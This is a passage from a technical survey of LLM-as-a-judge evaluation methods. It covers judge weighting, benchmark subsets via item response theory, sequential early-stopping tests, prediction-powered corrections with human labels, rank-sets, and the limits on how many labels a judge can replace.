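In another test, the researchers combined six weak judges with two strong ones. Weighting raised the correlation with the reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The reference was itself a weighted ranking from the full set of judges, so this shows that weighting recovers its own result from less data, but it is weaker evidence that the result is correct.

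The formula also leaves out systematic bias, the error that matters most here. Because every γ is positive, it assumes that all judges rank the models in the same order and differ only in how decisively they do so. A judge that systematically favors its own company's models violates this assumption. Xu and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent once strengths and weights are taken into account. But if most of the panel favors long answers, a judge that does so strongly and consistently can get a high weight.

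Weighting the judges improved Kohli's correlated panel only slightly, even when the weights drew on human labels. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on the first collection from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across all four collections, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent errors. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on another collection.

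### Consistent but wrong

Anand used SummEval, the collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, to test whether more consistent judging also brings a ranking closer to that of experts. The test compared the judges' ranking of 16 summarisation systems with the combined ratings of three experts.

| Design | Reliability | Kendall's τ with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 articles, one judge | 0.711 | 0.596 |
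| 50 articles, nine judges | 0.959 | 0.710 |

The larger design used 45 times as many scores and was almost perfectly reliable. Yet its τ of 0.710 means that it put about 17 of the 120 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the experts, compared with about 24 for the small design. Agreement with the experts had stopped improving over the last four designs Anand tried, so more articles and judges would probably have changed little.

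The results were worse at the top of the ranking. Depending on the design, the judges' top three contained 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 18.8% for a random choice. Adding articles or judges didn't improve the overlap.

The experts are an imperfect standard too. Relative to the differences between systems, individual experts disagreed about two and a half to five times as much as the LLM judges did, and crowd workers disagreed even more. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from noise in the experts' ratings. The test also covers only one aspect of quality on an old summarisation task, so its exact figures may not apply to chatbots. But the judges' reliability of 0.959 did not reveal the mismatch, because it measures only how well the judges would reproduce their own ranking.

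## Ranking with fewer prompts and human labels

Only human labels can show whether a consistent judge also agrees with people, but each label costs far more than a judge's verdict. The cost of verdicts also adds up, especially in a round-robin. Designers can reduce these costs by testing new models on a small fixed subset of the prompts, stopping each comparison once the winner is clear, or using a few human labels to correct many verdicts.

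### Small subsets of a benchmark

Many prompts in a benchmark are nearly redundant, because the models that do well on one also do well on the others. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this redundancy to predict a model's full score from about 100 prompts. Their method needs the results of older models that have completed the whole benchmark. It fits a formula from exam research, known as item response theory, to those results:

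P(model does well on the prompt) = logistic(α · θ − β)

Here θ lists the model's abilities, α is how much the prompt depends on each ability, and β is the prompt's difficulty. The method then works as follows:

1. It sorts the prompts into 100 groups with similar values of α and β.
2. It keeps the most typical prompt from each group and weights it by the size of the group. A prompt that stands for 16 of 805 prompts counts for 2% of the score.
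3. The new model answers only these 100 prompts.
4. The program estimates the model's abilities from the results and predicts how it would do on the other prompts.
5. The final score combines the weighted average from step 3 with the predictions from step 4.

For AlpacaEval 2.0, the researchers had results from 100 models on all 805 prompts. In one test, they chose the subset of prompts using the older models' results and tried it on the newest quarter of the models. With 100 prompts, the best methods estimated the full win rate to within about two percentage points on average.

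That is accurate enough to place a new model roughly, but not to order the top ten, where the median gap between neighbours is 1.1 points. The advantage over random selection also depends on the models. If every prompt is either a win or a loss, the win rate on 100 random prompts differs from the win rate on all 805 by an average of 3.7 points for a model that wins half the time, but by only 2.2 points for one that wins 10%. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the judge's result on those 805 prompts, including its sampling error and bias.

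The method assumes that prompts interchangeable for old models will be interchangeable for new ones. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when capabilities rise quickly, and recommend updating the subset regularly.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the methods learn only from weaker models and then predict the scores of the strongest 30%. A plain average over random prompts beat every other method except AIPW, including the item-response method from *tinyBenchmarks*. AIPW also starts from a random sample, and its confidence intervals overlapped with the plain average's. When the old and new models were similar, the more elaborate methods did better than both AIPW and the plain average. The split by date in *tinyBenchmarks* was probably an easier test, because the newest models on a leaderboard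 aren't always the strongest.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random subsets of prompts often predict the full result well but are unstable, so an unlucky draw can mislead. For a model with a 50% win rate, about 1 in 20 random subsets of 100 prompts would be off by more than nine points. Giving every model the same random prompts cancels part of this error.

### Stopping once the winner is clear

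A fixed schedule uses every prompt on every pair of models, even if the first ten leave little doubt about the winner. But stopping early is risky with an ordinary significance test. Each check is another chance of a false positive, so someone who checks after every verdict and stops at the first significant result will find a difference between equal models in far more than 5% of tests.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that remains valid no matter how often one checks the results. To compare two models, the test keeps a running total of the evidence that each is better, starting at 1. After each prompt, it multiplies the winner's total by 2ν and the loser's by 2(1 − ν), where ν is a guess, between 0.5 and 1, at how often the better model wins. The test stops when either total reaches 1/α,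 where α is the accepted risk of picking the wrong model. At α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

With ν fixed at 0.8, each win multiplies a model's total by 1.6 and each loss multiplies it by 0.4. A short test might go like this:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| A's total | 1.6 | 2.56 | 1.02 | 1.64 | 2.62 | 4.19 | 6.71 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 27.5 |
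| B's total | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

The test stops after the tenth prompt and picks A. Without the loss on the third prompt, it would have stopped after seven. In a real run, the program re-estimates ν from the earlier results before each prompt.

The threshold works because a model's total doesn't grow on average unless the model is better. If A wins half the time, the average multiplier is ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1. A total that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

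With the best choice of ν, the expected number of prompts is roughly:

ln(1/α) / (w ln(2w) + (1 − w) ln(2(1 − w)))

Here w is the better model's win rate. At α = 5%, this gives about 16 prompts for a win rate of 80%, 150 for 60% and 3,700 for 52%. The test therefore saves the most prompts when one model is much better than the other, and nobody has to identify those pairs in advance. Close pairs still take thousands of prompts, and a test of two equally good models may never stop.

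### Choosing prompts and pairs

The test needs fewer prompts if it concentrates on informative ones. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.6 Flash read the remaining prompts and ten earlier results, then predicted which model would win on which prompts. It didn't see the answers. The program used these predictions to pick prompts likely to add to one of the totals, mostly the larger one.

Without a correction, choosing prompts that the leading model should win would bias the test in its favor. Suppose a benchmark is half coding and half writing, and model A wins every coding prompt and loses every writing prompt. The two models are equal overall, but if the program draws coding prompts 60% of the time, A wins 60% of the comparisons. With ν = 0.8, A's total would grow by an average of 12% per prompt.

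To prevent this, the program also multiplies both totals by the prompt's target probability divided by the probability with which it was actually drawn. This weight is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 for a coding prompt and 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for a writing prompt. A's average multiplier is then:

0.6 × 0.83 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.4 = 1

A's total no longer grows on average. Bad predictions from Gemini slow the test but don't make it invalid, because the weights depend only on how the program drew the prompts.

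A sorting algorithm decides which models to compare. Merge sort, for example, splits the models into two halves, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining model from each. For 20 models it needs at most 69 of the 190 pairs, about as many as SWIM. Like SWIM, it skips most pairs and so can miss cycles.

The program also allows a higher risk of error on some pairs. It first collects 20 results for a pair to estimate how close the models are. If they are close, confirming the winner takes many more results and a mistake does little harm to the ranking, so the program raises α for that pair.

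### How much the adaptive method saved

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed three existing collections of preferences. They ranked 46 models from the Arena collection, which has 140,000 votes. They also ranked 19 of the models in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has 16,000 votes, also from Arena. The third collection, UltraFeedback, has 63,000 preferences and 17 models. Its preferences come from GPT-4's scores, while the Arena and PPE votes come from people.

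The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the preferences in the full collection, and what share of those preferences each method used. A random order would agree with 50% of the full collection's preferences. Active Testing, an older method that favours prompts with uncertain outcomes, is combined here with quicksort. Active Ranking keeps collecting results until the models' win rates clearly differ.

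| Method | Arena: agreement | Used | PPE: agreement | Used | UltraFeedback: agreement | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method with quicksort | 61.0% | 9.7% | 59.3% | 21.8% | 74.7% | 6.8% |
| Same, with random prompts | 61.3% | 13.4% | 58.6% | 27.1% | 74.8% | 11.9% |
| Active Testing | 60.6% | 19.0% | 59.2% | 30.9% | 75.0% | 19.9% |
| Active Ranking | 59.8% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 51.8% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
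| Bradley-Terry | 62.6% | 100% | 59.8% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |

The new method used between 7% and 22% of the data. Most of the saving came from sorting and early stopping, since even with random prompts the method used only 12% to 27%. On Arena, Bradley-Terry improved on a random order by 12.6 points and the new method by 11.0. The new method therefore lost about an eighth of Bradley-Terry's gain, which is a larger loss than the 1.6-point gap suggests.

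These percentages also depend on how many votes were collected. If PPE had ten times as many votes per pair, the same test might have stopped after the same number of votes, which would then be about 2% of the total.

A complete ranking from so little data is uncertain in places. On PPE, Kendall's τ was only 0.51 between the new method's order of the top ten models and the order that best fitted all the votes. Even with every vote, only 22 of their 45 pairs had a statistically clear winner. The variable error limit also weakens the guarantee, because the program could raise α as high as 99% for a single pair, making that result little more than a guess.

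### Replacing the voters with a judge

With an LLM judge, the test controls the risk of picking the model that the judge rates lower, but not the risk of picking the model that people like less. If the judge's bias reverses the order of two models, the test will usually pick the wrong one, and a stricter α makes that more likely.

In their study of length bias, Xu and colleagues found that adaptive testing helps little if the judge's bias isn't corrected. With 120 comparisons by a Llama model, choosing the comparisons adaptively raised the share of the best answers found from 50% to 51%. Correcting for the bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

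To limit position bias, the designers should average the verdicts from both orders and enter the average as one result. A tie leaves both totals unchanged apart from the weight for the choice of prompt.

When a judge replaces human voters, using another language model to choose prompts would save money mainly if the chatbots' own answers are expensive to generate. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues paid for one Gemini call per vote, which came to between 2 and 10 cents for every vote saved. That is cheap compared with a human vote, but a judge's verdict costs 2.5 cents, by LMSYS's estimate of $25 for Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts. Early stopping and sorting still help with random prompts, but the program has to wait for each result before continuing with that pair, whereas a judge can process a fixed schedule all at once.

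### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts and prefers A on 58% of them. On another 100 randomly chosen prompts, the designers also ask a person:

| | Person prefers A | Person prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 46 | 14 |
| Judge prefers B | 6 | 34 |

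The judge prefers A on 60 of these prompts and people prefer A on 52, so the judge seems to overrate A by eight points. The corrected estimate is:

58% + (52% − 60%) = 50%

The judge's verdicts alone give an interval of 58% ± 3.1 points, which makes A look clearly better. The corrected interval is 50% ± 9.2 points and contains no evidence that either model is better. It is much wider because the estimate of the judge's bias rests on only 100 prompts:

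variance = Var(judge) / 1,000 + Var(judge − human) / 100

The 100 human labels alone would have given 52% ± 9.8 points, so the 1,000 verdicts barely helped. A refinement gives the judge less weight when its verdicts don't follow the human labels closely:

52% + λ × (58% − 60%)

The best λ here is 0.56, which gives 50.9% ± 8.0 points. Human labels alone would need about 150 prompts to be as precise.

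This correction works only if the designers choose the labelled prompts at random. If people label only the hardest prompts, the designers learn the judge's bias on those prompts, not on the whole benchmark.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the judge's result using how often the judge is right when people prefer A and how often it is right when they don't. In the example, the judge picks A on 88.5% of the prompts where people prefer A and on 29.2% of the rest. A true win rate of 48.6% would produce the judge's 58%, because 0.486 × 88.5% + 0.514 × 29.2% = 58%. The correction needs many more labels when the judge is close to guessing. According to the paper's formula, a judge that is right 55% of the time needs about 25 times as many labels as one that is right 80% of the time before the correction reliably reduces bias.

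### Rank-sets

The same correction can produce a ranking with valid margins of error. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) give each model a rank-set, a range of plausible places. They set this range by counting the models that are clearly better and clearly worse, as with Bradley-Terry ratings, but they use the corrected win rates. With enough data, there is at least a 95% chance that all the rank-sets contain their models' true places.

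This joint guarantee makes the method conservative. For 12 models, a difference counts as clear only if it exceeds 4.6 standard errors, compared with about 3.4 under a Bonferroni correction for all 66 pairs.

The researchers tested it on 12 models with votes from Arena. Each trial used a judge's verdicts on 6,336 comparisons and human votes on 990 of them, or 15 per pair of models. They compared the results with rank-sets based on human votes for all 6,336 comparisons.

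With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the rank-sets were narrow but often wrong. For 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, the place that appeared most often in the rank-sets differed from the human result. Adding the 990 human votes reduced this to 3 models. Combining those votes with verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave better results than the votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's verdicts did not. More human votes improved the results quickly at first, then less and less.

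### Very small samples

The formulas behind these corrections assume a fairly large number of labels. Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, adapts nine common significance tests to small samples in which people have labelled only part of the data. In simulations with 2,046 scenarios per test, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%, while ordinary tests on the judge's raw scores often had a much higher rate.

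The package does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. Even 15 labels give little information about which of two closely matched chatbots is better, because the interval around a win rate near 50% is about ±25 percentage points. If the judge's verdicts add as much information as 50% more labels would, the interval narrows only to about ±21 points.

Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction when agreement is high. When judges gave scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a range researchers usually describe as almost perfect. A likely reason is that an accurate judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one model becomes statistically significant.

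The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. With n labelled prompts out of N in total, the verdicts make the labels worth this many times as much:

1 / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example with 100 human labels, ρ² is 0.37, just under the recommended 0.4.

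### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

As the number of judge verdicts grows without limit, the formula approaches 1 / (1 − ρ²). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better when each result is a yes or no and the prompts are a random sample. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

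For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on a test with known answers, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers, and its ten mistakes are rejections of correct ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then correct. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's grades are at most as informative as 180 human labels alone.

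The limit is higher for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the labels could be worth up to four times as much. This matters for problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and for evaluating weak models with a strong judge. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the factor with yes-or-no verdicts was above two only for Llama 2 7B, by far the weakest model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but hardly changed the limit for strong models.

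The condition has a different meaning in pairwise comparison, where a model's score is its win rate. Two close models each win about half the time, and nearly every judge agrees with people more often than that. The proof of the factor of two therefore doesn't apply, but the formula with ρ² does. If the judge's errors favour both models equally, ρ = 2a − 1, where a is the judge's rate of agreement with people. The table assumes unlimited verdicts from the judge, and its last column uses the earlier figure of 783 labels for detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power.

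| Agreement with people | Value of 100 human labels | Labels needed at a 55% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 104 | about 750 |
| 70% | 119 | about 660 |
| 80% | 156 | about 500 |
| 85% | 196 | about 400 |
| 90% | 278 | about 280 |

A judge therefore has to agree with people more than 85% of the time to save over half of the labels. Dorner and colleagues found savings close to half for some models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and the human raters agreed about 85% of the time with ties excluded. The judges in Han and Kim's study agreed with Arena's voters on only about 54% to 70% of recent comparisons, so they would save at most about a sixth of the labels.

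The designers also need human labels for every model they rank. They would need fewer labels if they assumed that the judge has the same bias towards every model, but such a bias doesn't change the ranking, so it needs no correction.
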